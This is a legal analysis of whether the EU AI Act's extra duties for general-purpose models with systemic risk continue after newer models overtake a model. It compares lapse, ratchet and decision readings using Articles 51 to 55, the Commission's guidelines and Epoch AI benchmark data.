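# Whether EU systemic-risk obligations for AI models end when a model falls behind the frontier

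## What makes an AI model a "systemic-risk" model in EU law, and which duties follow?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products and services, but Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models on which many companies build. Every provider of such a model (the company or body that develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it in the EU under its own name) has some duties, and providers of models "with systemic risk" have more. A model belongs to this class because it ranks with the most advanced models, and that group changes every few months as developers release new ones. In an early set of questions and answers, the European Commission described systemic risks as coming from the most advanced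 models "at any given point in time", or from others with an equivalent impact. A provider may keep a model on sale long after better ones appear, and the Act does not state plainly whether the extra duties continue through that period.

### The definitions

Under Article 3(63), an AI model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The Act sets no numerical threshold, but in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ("the Guidelines"), the European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary arithmetic steps of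 a computation) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This test is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech exceeds the compute threshold but is not general-purpose, because it performs only one task.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities, on which the classification mostly depends, as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Recital 111, one of the numbered explanations that precede the law's articles, repeats the phrase. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's edition, pairs each article with its recitals. The definition contains no test score or date, so lawyers can disagree about whether an old model should be compared with its contemporaries or with today's most advanced models.

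Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as "a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general ...". The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that companies build on it. Examples in Recital 110 include models that lower the barriers to making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help attackers find and exploit software vulnerabilities, copy themselves or train other models, or facilitate disinformation.

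Read strictly, these definitions mean that a model whose capabilities fall short of the leading models' would present no "systemic risk" in the legal sense, even if it could help someone do serious damage, because the risk has to be specific to capabilities it does not have. The legislators seem to have partly recognized this problem. Recital 111 treats a significant impact on the internal market "due to its reach" as an alternative ground for classification, and one of the routes into the class, described below, allows for it.

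Because nobody can rank every model on every capability, the Act also uses training computation as a proxy. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model. Under Recital 111, the total includes computation used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material that an algorithm, often another AI model, produces. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk adds that the computation used to generate synthetic data counts unless the data are publicly accessible, but the computation used to train the generating model does not.

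A model's cumulative training compute never falls, so a model that crossed 10^25 FLOP in 2024 is still above the threshold for the compute presumption in 2026, whatever its competitors can do by then. But the definition behind the presumption refers to the capabilities of "the most advanced" models, which change as the field advances. To keep the two aligned, Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, amending the thresholds when that is necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art". As of 27 July 2026, the figure in Article 51(2) was still 10^25.

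### How a model enters the class

A model usually qualifies under Article 51(1)(a), because it has high-impact capabilities or the law presumes that it does, and its provider must then notify the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* text sets the deadline at two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that it will. The second trigger usually matters more, because training on this scale takes planning and a large upfront allocation of computing resources. The European Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run starts, and to notify it then if the estimate passes the threshold. The notification gives the estimated compute to two significant figures (2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, for example) and explains how the provider made the estimate. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring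 the total throughout the model's life, since later training can push the model past the threshold well after its release.

The European Commission applies this route more narrowly than it is worded. Article 51(1)(a) covers models with high-impact capabilities, regardless of how they acquired them. A model that matched the most capable models after only 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training would fit that wording, and Article 52(1) would then seem to require its provider to notify the Commission. But the Commission tells providers of models under 10^25 FLOP that it expects neither notification nor compliance with the safety and security duties unless it has designated the model. In practice, compute alone determines who has to notify, except for heavily modified versions of models already in the class.

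On this route, the duties begin when the model meets the condition. They don't depend on an official decision or on the provider's notification. The provider may include a rebuttal with the notification, arguing that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, but the European Commission states explicitly that the duties still apply while it considers the arguments.

How much the provider must do before release is less clear. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run and wants risk assessment and mitigation throughout. Yet Article 2(8), which appears unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes research, testing and development activity from the regulation until a model reaches the market or goes into service. The Guidelines settle the question for enforcement purposes, but a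 provider could still contest it.

A second way in is designation under Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4). Here the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel that advises it, that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities. It has regard to the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act. Those that recital 111 mentions include:

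- the quality or size of the training data set;
- the number of business users and end users;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its autonomy and scalability;
- the tools it can use.

A model of middling ability with very many users could qualify, because the criteria include "an impact equivalent" and the number of users. Reach can partly substitute for capability here, which could matter for an older model that remains popular. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision.

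The Commission can also designate a model that its provider should have notified but did not. This power comes from the last sentence of Article 52(1), and recital 113 extends it to models whose qualifying features were previously unknown. On the Commission's reading, the duties apply from when the model first met the condition in Article 51(1)(a), not from the date of the decision. On this reading, a provider that failed to notify has been in breach of the extra duties since that earlier date, and it also risks a fine for the missing notification.

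The starting dates suggest that the two kinds of designation have different legal effects. An Annex XIII designation creates the systemic-risk status, while a designation after a failure to notify only confirms a status that had already arisen by operation of law, as it would have if the provider had notified on time. It is easier to argue that a status can end without a decision if it also began without one, rather than being conferred by the Commission. The disagreement over overtaken models is partly based on this difference.

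### The duties

Some duties apply to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, whether or not the model is classed as systemic-risk. *Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, contains four main ones. The provider must write and update technical documentation, including the training and testing process and evaluation results, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models). It must also maintain documentation that helps companies building the model into their own AI systems understand what it can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rightsholders' decisions to opt their works out of text and data mining. And it must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training. Under Article 54, providers from outside the EU must also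 appoint an authorised representative in the EU.

Article 53(2) exempts providers of free and open-source models from both documentation duties if the model's parameters, architecture and usage information are public. This exception does not cover systemic-risk models, so an open-source provider whose model is classified as systemic-risk must meet those two duties as well as the special ones.

The special duties are in Article 55(1). As the European Commission summarises them in its questions and answers on the Guidelines, the provider must:

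- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether these lie in the development of the model, its placing on the market or its use;
- track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, without undue delay, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities;
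- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 places the reporting duty on the provider of the underlying model, so the provider has to watch for incidents in products that other companies may have built.

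These summaries give no end date for any of the four duties. Under recital 114, which the European Commission quotes in the Guidelines, providers should "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks" and take measures along the model's entire lifecycle. Because the duties continue after release, what later happens to the model matters.

### Which texts bind, and from when

The Act is an EU regulation and binds providers directly, whereas the European Commission's Guidelines are not binding. The Commission says so at the outset and adds that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Guidelines still matter in practice because only the Commission can enforce Chapter V of the Act, and it says it will base its enforcement on them. Where the Act is silent, a provider can use the Guidelines to judge what the Commission is likely to do, though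 the Court could decide differently.

The July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. A provider that signs it and follows its concrete measures can use it to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Signing does not create a presumption of conformity, which would require the regulator to start by assuming that the provider complies. Under Article 53(4), only European harmonised standards create that presumption. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council described the codes as having "limited legal effect" in a recital to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

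The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year, the AI Office offered to work closely with providers, particularly signatories of the Code, and said it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. The European Commission says it enforces full compliance from 2 August 2026, including through fines, although providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

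The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is a package of amendments intended to simplify the AI Act, but it changes very little for general-purpose models. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (Cuatrecasas, 2026) reports that it entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after its publication. It postpones the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Its amendments skip from Article 50(7) to Article 56(6), leaving Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. In Article 3, it rewrites the definition of a safety component and adds two definitions of company size, but leaves points 63 to 65 as they were. The amendment to Article 56(6) removes the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by implementing act and requires it to publish its assessment of the code's adequacy. The legislators therefore had an opportunity to revise the classification rules in 2026,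 two years into a period of rapid model turnover, and kept the 2024 wording.

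## Does the legal test compare an old model with today's frontier?

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, notifies the Commission and releases the model while it ranks among the best in the world. Eighteen months later a dozen newer models outperform it, but the company still sells it. The wording that the legislators left untouched in 2026 supports at least three answers to whether the company still owes the extra duties for this model:

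- On the lapse reading, the systemic-risk status and its duties ended by themselves when the model stopped matching the most advanced models.
- On the ratchet reading, the model stays in the class however far it falls behind.
- On the decision reading, the status lasts until the Commission decides otherwise.

These names are only labels for interpretations of the text. The Guidelines explain how a model enters the systemic-risk class and how its provider can contest this, but their section on classification has no paragraph about a model that newer ones overtake after notification. The European Commission's questions and answers on the Guidelines have no entry on it either. Unless the Court of Justice rules on the point, a provider has to work from the wording, which supports more than one interpretation.

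### Lapse: the model no longer meets the condition

Article 51(1)(a) classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it "has" high-impact capabilities. A condition in the present tense normally has to hold now, and nothing in the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page ties the comparison with the most advanced models to the time of release. An unchanged model could therefore meet the condition in 2025 and fail it in 2026 because more capable models had been released.

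The definition of systemic risk supports the same reading, because the risk must be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's paraphrase goes further, describing systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models. If that is right, a provider has no systemic risks to assess or mitigate once its model is no longer among the most advanced. The Commission already accepts this reasoning for rebuttals, where a provider may show that its model presents no systemic risk by showing that it lacks high-impact capabilities.

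The best support for the lapse reading is paragraph 38 of the Guidelines, where the European Commission writes that the level of capability a model needs to count as one of the most advanced "is expected to change over time" as capabilities increase and risks evolve. The Commission adds that it has no fixed level in mind. Annex XIII of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also fits this reading because it refers to "state of the art thresholds" for determining high-impact capabilities. If the required level rose only for new models, two models with identical test scores could have different duties because one came out earlier, and it is hard to see what safety purpose that would serve.

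Another argument rests on proportionality, the principle of EU law that a burden must not go further than its aim requires. The extra duties are expensive. If they are meant to control the risks of the most advanced models, then requiring a company to run state-of-the-art adversarial tests on a model two generations old looks excessive, especially if the same staff could be testing its newest one.

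None of these arguments is conclusive. The word "has" also appears in Article 51(1)(b), the designation route, where a model qualifies if, "based on a decision of the Commission", it has equivalent capabilities or impact. A designated model does not leave the class automatically when its capabilities slip, because Article 52(5) provides for the Commission to reassess it. So the present tense alone cannot show that a model's status ends automatically. A supporter of the lapse reading can fairly answer that only the designation route mentions a decision, but that argument relies on the structure of the two routes rather than on the verb.

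"Specific to" can also be read another way. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, neither of which refers to other models. If a model can give useful help to someone building a weapon, a competitor's new release does not remove that ability, though whether overtaken models remain dangerous in practice is a separate empirical question. "Specific to" could therefore mean that the risk comes from capabilities that were exceptional when the model acquired them. This reading fits the Commission's paraphrase less well but fits the examples in recital 110 better, since a model can lower barriers to weapons development without being the best.

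Paragraph 38 establishes that the standard changes, but not how often the European Commission must compare a given model with it. The standard could rise for new models without removing those already in the class. The proportionality argument may also call for lighter duties rather than none. The Commission writes that risk assessment and mitigation measures should be "proportionate to the systemic risks", which leaves room for a provider to do less for an old model that remains in the class.

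The compute presumption is a bigger obstacle. It is also written in the present tense. In the text on the European Commission's page, it applies when the training computation "is greater than" the threshold. The model in the example still meets that condition after eighteen months, so any assessment of whether it "has" high-impact capabilities now starts from the presumption that it does, before anyone looks at test results.

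Providers can rebut the presumption with evidence, but the European Commission places the burden on them, expects arguments that manifestly call the presumption into question, and decides whether to accept those arguments. The presumption applies to almost every notified model, since compute normally triggers notification.

In a narrower form, the lapse reading still gives a provider a possible defence against a fine, though this is less useful than a clear end date. If the provider stopped complying and the Commission moved to fine it, the provider could try to prove that its model had left the leading group long before. If the Court held that a provider may rebut the presumption at any time, and not only with its notification, the model's status would have ended without any decision. But the provider would learn this only at the end of the case, after risking a fine.

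### How many models count as "the most advanced"?

The lapse reading also requires deciding what to compare the old model with. The simplest option is whichever model is best at the moment. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measured how long each leading model kept the top score between the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 and June 2026. GPT-4 led for 352 days. Seventeen models have led since then, for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

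If only the most capable model had high-impact capabilities, the duties would typically end about seven weeks after release. The Act's time limits would make little sense under that reading. A provider has up to two weeks to notify the Commission, and the provider of a designated model must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, more than three times as long as the typical lead. Providers must also assess and mitigate risks "continuously", which would be an odd word for an obligation that typically lasts less than two months.

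Epoch AI's method shortens the leads somewhat because it counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. Epoch AI notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes, but that would not make the strict version tenable.

The definition refers to the most advanced "models", in the plural, and a model qualifies if it merely matches them. The European Commission likewise asks whether a model is "amongst" the most advanced. So the comparison must be with a group rather than a single model, but neither the Act nor the Guidelines specify the group's size, whether as a number of models, a share of the market or a distance from the leader.

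A rough calculation shows how much this choice matters. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In the data to June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led with 161.3 points. The table shows four possible widths for the group, with examples of models just inside and just outside it at that time. The last column shows how long a former leader would take to fall outside the group at that pace.

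| Distance below the leader that still counts | Example inside the group | Example outside the group | Time until a former leader drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | Claude Opus 4.8 (158.3; May 2026) | GPT-5.4 (156.2; March 2026) | about 3 months |
| 8 points | GPT-5.2 (153.8; December 2025) | GPT-5 (150.0; August 2025) | about 7 months |
| 12 points | GPT-5 (150.0; August 2025) | Claude Opus 4.1 (144.3; August 2025) | about 10 months |
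| 20 points | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.8; February 2025) | GPT-4.1 (137.5; April 2025) | about 17 months |

The definition does not favour any row over another. The six-month wait before reassessment perhaps counts against the narrowest group, since many designated models would have left it before their providers could request reassessment. Otherwise, the choice is a matter of policy, and it would affect whole categories of developers. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on average, or about four months. A slightly narrower group would exclude most open-weight models on capability grounds, while widening it slightly would bring in the best of them.

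The scores are also too imprecise for a narrow boundary. Epoch AI's confidence interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.4 to 170.3, which is wider than either of the two smaller groups in the table. A provider whose model scored near the edge of such a group could not tell from this index whether the model belonged to it.

The Act also does not require a single overall score. Article 3(64) refers to "capabilities" without stating whether a model must match the leading models in every area or only in one important area. An older model might be far behind in mathematics and still match the best at writing persuasive text. Recital 111, in the Hannes Snellman edition, adds that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release, or once deployers work with it. An old model's standing could therefore improve for a while as users find out what it can do. The Commission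 is responsible for specifying the technical tools for this comparison through delegated acts, and its July 2025 Guidelines still described that as future work.

The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes unreleased research models, so a stronger model that a laboratory keeps for internal testing does not seem to count among "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The stronger model would push an older product out of the class, if at all, only after its release.

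The newer model that puts an older one behind the frontier may come from the same company. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores about three points higher on the index, on 23 April. On a strict lapse reading, a provider could end the extra duties for a model by launching its successor, even if most customers had not yet switched. Comparing the older model with a wider group of leading models would delay this effect but not prevent it. The Commission could designate the older model because of its reach, but it would need a new decision for each popular model that fell behind, and the extra duties would not apply to that model until the decision was made.

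### Ratchet: once classified, always classified?

The ratchet reading avoids all these measurement problems. Its main support is that a model's total training compute never falls. If crossing 10^25 FLOP puts a model in the systemic-risk class, the model stays above that threshold permanently, and the provider, the Commission and the public can all check this without ranking models against each other.

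This argument depends on the threshold staying at 10^25. Recital 111 calls that figure an "initial threshold" that "should be adjusted over time". If the Commission raised it to 10^26, the model in the example would no longer fall under the presumption, even though its training compute had not changed.

The Commission has accepted that the compute threshold captures more and more models. In 2025 its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law, a publication of the law firm Pinsent Masons, that large numbers of models had likely exceeded the threshold, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities are also possible with less compute. He said the threshold should be adjusted over time, as the Act foresees. This is hard to reconcile with a strict ratchet, under which a class meant for exceptional models would grow with every large training run and never shrink. But it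 does not mean that older models drop out before the Commission acts.

Compute is also becoming a poor guide to which models are ahead. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scores 141.8. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24, just under the threshold, and scores 149.7. The presumption therefore applies to the weaker model but not the stronger one. A supporter of the ratchet reading can correctly reply that a presumption can be crude and that the Commission can still designate the newer model. That reply supports using compute to bring models into the class, but it gives no separate reason to keep a model there once better evidence shows that it has fallen behind.

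A subtler argument relies on the word "recorded". High-impact capabilities are defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", and a record can be historical. On this view, the capabilities recorded in the leading models of 2025 still count, so a model that matched them in 2025 still has high-impact capabilities.

Applied literally, however, this interpretation would cover far more than old flagships. If models can be compared with any past leader, a new model would have high-impact capabilities as soon as it matched a leader from several years ago. OpenAI's o1 held the top position from December 2024, and Epoch AI gives it a score of 142.7. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148.4 after an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training, little more than half the threshold. It would count as a systemic-risk model,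 and so would a growing number of smaller models every year. That contradicts the Commission's position that the level is not fixed. It would also make the words "most advanced" in the definition nearly meaningless, because most new general-purpose models would eventually qualify.

The more modest explanation is that "recorded" refers to evidence. A capability counts if somebody has measured or otherwise documented it, rather than just claimed or predicted it. Article 51(1)(a) fits this explanation because it calls for an evaluation with technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". The word would then not determine the date of the comparison. A supporter of the ratchet reading could still compare each model with the records that existed when it entered the class. This would avoid bringing all the newer, smaller models into the class, but the fixed date would have to come from somewhere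 else in the law.

Two paragraphs of the Guidelines suggest that the European Commission applies the test once, at the start. Paragraph 27 classifies a model "from the moment" it meets one of the conditions, and under paragraph 39 the Commission assesses whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". Providers also have to submit the information they know at that time, including forecast benchmark results if training is not complete.

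But "from the moment" sets only a beginning and leaves open whether there is an end. The date in paragraph 39 also has an ordinary procedural explanation. Under Article 52(2), the provider presents its arguments "with its notification", so that is when the Commission has something to assess. The date is therefore weak evidence that the same comparison can never be made again.

If the test applies at notification, a model could be among the most advanced on its forecast results but already trail the frontier when it goes on sale. Notification should usually come before the main training run, and that run and the testing that follows can take months. Going by Epoch AI's median, the leading model may change more than once in that time. A strict ratchet would permanently hold a model that has fallen behind to the comparison made at notification. If its provider had overestimated its abilities,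 its classification would then depend on a wrong forecast.

Two recitals, on the European Commission's *Recital 114* and *Recital 115* pages, refer to the model's lifecycle. The first calls for continuous risk assessment and mentions post-market monitoring. The second applies the lifecycle wording to cybersecurity, qualified by "if appropriate". The Commission takes the lifecycle to include market availability and use, so on a simple reading the duties last as long as people use the model.

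But both recitals address providers of models "with systemic risks", so they describe what a provider does while its model is in that class, not how long the model stays there. A rule that doctors must keep up their training throughout their careers does not stop them from leaving the profession. Recitals also help interpret a regulation but create no obligations of their own, so they could hardly extend a status that the articles had ended.

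The mentions of post-market monitoring and the whole lifecycle still count against the strict version of lapse, because legislators who expected the status to disappear within weeks would have had no reason to include them. The wording suggests that legislators expected the status to last through a good part of a model's commercial life, which is compatible with a wide leading group, a ratchet or a status that ends by decision.

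### Decision: the status lasts until the Commission ends it

Under the decision reading, the standard moves, as in paragraph 38, but as in the ratchet reading, a model does not leave the class merely because a competitor has released something better. The duties continue until the Commission has applied the current standard to the model and reached a conclusion.

Under Article 52(5), as given on the European Commission's page, the provider of a designated model may ask the Commission to reassess whether the model "can still be considered to present systemic risks", for new reasons that have arisen since the designation. The Commission then decides, among other options, whether to "maintain" the designation. The word "still" shows that the status is not permanent, because the legislators evidently thought that a model could stop presenting systemic risks. The status does not lapse automatically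 either, since there would then be little need for a request, a waiting period or a decision. The provision does not list falling behind as a reason, but a change in the state of the art since the designation seems to be the kind of new reason it is meant to cover.

The Commission also makes a decision when a provider notifies its model and tries to rebut the classification. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, Article 52(3) provides that the model "shall be considered" a systemic-risk model, with no time limit. Decisions of the EU institutions generally remain in force until the institution withdraws them or a court annuls them. If newer models later overtook this one, the Commission would have a reason to revisit its decision, but the decision would not lapse automatically.

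The European Commission's handling of successful rebuttals is even stronger evidence. If a provider proves that its model crossed the compute threshold but never had high-impact capabilities, the Commission treats the model as "no longer" in the class, and ends the duties from the moment it informs the provider that it accepts the rebuttal. Until then, the provider owes the duties in full. If a model that never matched the leaders needs a decision to leave the class, it is difficult to argue that a model that once matched them does not.

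A provider could argue, with some justification, that this is only the Commission's view and that the Act is less clear. Article 52(2) does not suspend the duties while the Commission considers the provider's arguments, but it does not expressly require full compliance in the meantime either. In enforcement, however, a provider will first have to deal with the Commission's view.

Legal certainty, another general principle of EU law, also favours a decision. People and companies must be able to know what the law requires of them, particularly when it provides for fines. Under the lapse reading, a provider would have to work out its obligations from the results of rival models that it does not control and may not be able to test properly. The AI Office raised a similar concern in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), which called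 benchmarks "still too immature" to be reliable criteria for deciding which models are general-purpose. It preferred compute, as an imperfect proxy that gave more legal certainty. The consultation was discussing the lower threshold, for general-purpose models as such, but comparing a model with all the leading ones is surely no easier.

Other companies also rely on the status. An open-source provider whose model left the class would regain its exemption from the documentation duties if it met the other conditions. If the status lapsed automatically, this could happen overnight and without notice to the businesses that had built products on the model, whereas a decision would give everyone a date for the change.

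Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and to keep it "up to date". Such a list works well if models enter and leave at identifiable moments. If each new release could end older models' systemic-risk status without notice, the Commission would have to compare all the models again every few weeks to keep the list accurate. If models could never leave the list, updating it would involve little more than adding names.

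This argument is limited because a model's status under the Act does not depend on its being listed, and the duties begin before the Commission could add it. The list may therefore only record changes in status that have already happened, including by lapse. It may also be incomplete, because the Commission must protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A model's absence from the list does not show that its provider's duties have ended, and a late correction would not show that the model had kept its status in the meantime.

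The decision reading is weakest in the most ordinary case, where a provider notifies its model and raises no objection. The model's status then begins without a decision, so the Commission has nothing to withdraw, and the right to request reassessment in Article 52(5) covers only models designated under Article 52(4). This gap is weak evidence for either of the other two readings because it fits both. The legislators may have wanted no way out for notified models, or they may have thought no procedure was necessary because a status that begins by operation of law also ends that way.

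A provider seems to be allowed to cite its model's rank among other models when rebutting the systemic-risk classification, at least if it does so with the notification. Article 52(2) requires it to show that the model presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". On a narrow reading, this wording would rule out the argument that a model has been overtaken, even if late rebuttals were allowed, because being overtaken is at first sight a fact about other models. But the Commission accepts arguments that a model lacks high-impact capabilities, and nobody can judge this without looking at other models.

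For a notified model, then, the decision reading has to rest mainly on the presumption. The model's compute total keeps it in the class until somebody with the power to do so accepts that the presumption no longer holds, or until the Commission raises the threshold above that total. This is a reasonable way to read Articles 51 and 52 together, and it conflicts with fewer provisions than either alternative. Strict lapse conflicts with the plural in the definition and with the Act's own time limits, while a strict ratchet conflicts with a standard that the Commission itself expects to move. Even so, nothing in Article 52 entitles a company that notified a model years ago to ask for the decision it needs once the model has been overtaken.

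## Which decisions can take a model out of the systemic-risk class?

Under the AI Act, providers have two procedures for getting a model out of the systemic-risk class, and the Commission can also remove models from it by raising the compute threshold. Each route applies only to some models. A provider whose model qualifies for none of them has to rely on general EU law and the Commission's willingness to reconsider.

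### Rebuttal with the notification

A provider has to present its rebuttal with the notification, usually before the main training run, so the rebuttal often concerns a model that has not been trained yet. The European Commission accepts forecasts, including those from scaling analyses, which use the results of smaller training runs to predict those of a larger one. It also strongly advises providers to include any other information relevant to capability, such as the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and the tools it will use.

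A provider can argue either that its model lacks high-impact capabilities or that the model has them but still presents no systemic risk. When judging the first argument, the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the compute threshold, so a provider has an easier case at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than at 3 × 10^25. When judging the second, it does not count safeguards, so a provider cannot get an old model out of the class by adding better filters. In the Commission's view, the model still poses systemic risks with safeguards in place, and they only help the provider meet its duties under Article 55.

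Before rejecting a rebuttal, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision, hears its response and gives it access to the file. It must give reasons whether it accepts or rejects the rebuttal. The consultation draft did not cover notification in detail, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of that draft with the final text. Companies therefore had little on notification to comment on in the 2025 consultation, which may be one reason the final procedure leaves later changes in a model's standing largely unaddressed.

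The European Commission counts the extra duties from the moment a model meets the compute threshold, and if it accepts the company's rebuttal, they stop when it informs the company. Suppose a company plans a 90-day training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a steady pace, and sends its notification and rebuttal before the run starts. The model passes the threshold of 10^25 FLOP on day 30. If the Commission rejects the rebuttal on day 80, the company has owed the duties since day 30. If it accepts the rebuttal and informs the company on day 80, the company still owed them for the previous 50 days. If it accepts on day 20, the duties presumably never begin, although the Guidelines do not discuss such an early acceptance. Neither Article 52 nor the Guidelines set a deadline for the Commission's answer, so even a provider with a good case cannot know how long it will have to comply while it waits.

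An acceptance is also conditional. The European Commission will require the provider to notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the decision turns out to have rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission may then turn the acceptance into a rejection, which puts the model in the class. Further training that made the model much more capable would be an obvious reason to do so, but a rival's new release would not, since it only leaves the model further behind.

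This exit mainly helps providers whose models passed the compute threshold without ranking among the best. The provider of a frontier model cannot credibly argue that its model is less capable than the best when it notifies the Commission, and by the time rivals have overtaken the model, the notification is long past. Updating the model does not seem to give the provider another chance to make the argument, because the Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model. Providers of some models released before August 2025 may be better placed, if they first notify the Commission after rivals have overtaken those models.

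### Reassessment of a designation

Only providers of models designated under Article 52(4) can request reassessment, and they must wait six months to do so. In the text on the European Commission's page, the Commission must take the request into account, but it "may" decide whether to reassess the model at all. If it reassesses the model and maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Neither the Act nor the Guidelines specify when the duties stop after a successful request. By analogy with an accepted rebuttal, they most likely stop when the Commission informs the provider.

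The Commission bases this reassessment on Annex XIII, which covers a model's reach as well as its capabilities. A popular model may therefore stay in the class even if its provider shows that many newer models outperform it.

### Raising the compute threshold

The Commission can also take models out of the systemic-risk class by amending the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act under Article 51(3). Providers cannot apply for this. The Commission wrote in an early Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, that it "may" update the threshold to keep singling out the most advanced models, but wrote in its later Q&A on the Guidelines that it "must" adjust the threshold when necessary. The article combines "shall" with "when necessary", so the Commission has a duty to act but largely decides when that duty arises.

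If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the law would no longer presume that the 3 × 10^25 FLOP model from the earlier example has high-impact capabilities. But the presumption is only a way to prove that a model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), and raising the threshold would not change that condition. Under the Act's wording, the model would still belong to the class if it still matched the most advanced models.

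In practice, a model that lost the presumption would probably lose the classification too. The Commission already leaves models below the threshold alone unless it has designated them, and it would presumably do the same if the threshold rose to 10^26. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act also treat the two steps as one, describing models above the threshold as "presumed to have high impact capabilities and are classified as presenting systemic risks". There would be little to dispute about an overtaken model, because the Commission would have to prove that the model was among the most advanced, and it is not.

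The effect also depends on how the model entered the class, because a higher threshold does not cancel earlier decisions about individual models.

| How the 3 × 10^25 FLOP model entered the class | Likely effect of a threshold of 10^26 |
|---|---|
| Notified without a rebuttal | The presumption ends, and the model stays in the class only if it still has high-impact capabilities |
| Notified, and the Commission rejected the rebuttal | The presumption ends, but the provider should ask the Commission to withdraw the rejection |
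| Designated because the provider failed to notify | The same applies to the designation, and the provider remains liable for its earlier breach |
| Designated under Annex XIII, for example after an accepted rebuttal | No direct effect, but the provider can cite the new threshold when it asks for a reassessment |

The Commission could clear up most of these doubts by stating in the delegated act what happens to models between the old threshold and the new one. But Article 51(3) covers only thresholds, benchmarks and indicators, so the Commission probably could not use it to create a new right of reassessment. Providers would also have some warning, because Article 97 gives the European Parliament and the Council three months to object to such an act, and either can extend that period by another three.

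The Commission has reason to hesitate before raising the threshold to 10^26. Some newer models outperform older ones that took far more compute to train, so the higher threshold would release some highly capable new models along with old flagships. The Commission would then have to designate the new models individually to keep them in the class. A regulator mainly worried about new models might prefer to keep the low threshold, even though overtaken models would also stay in the class.

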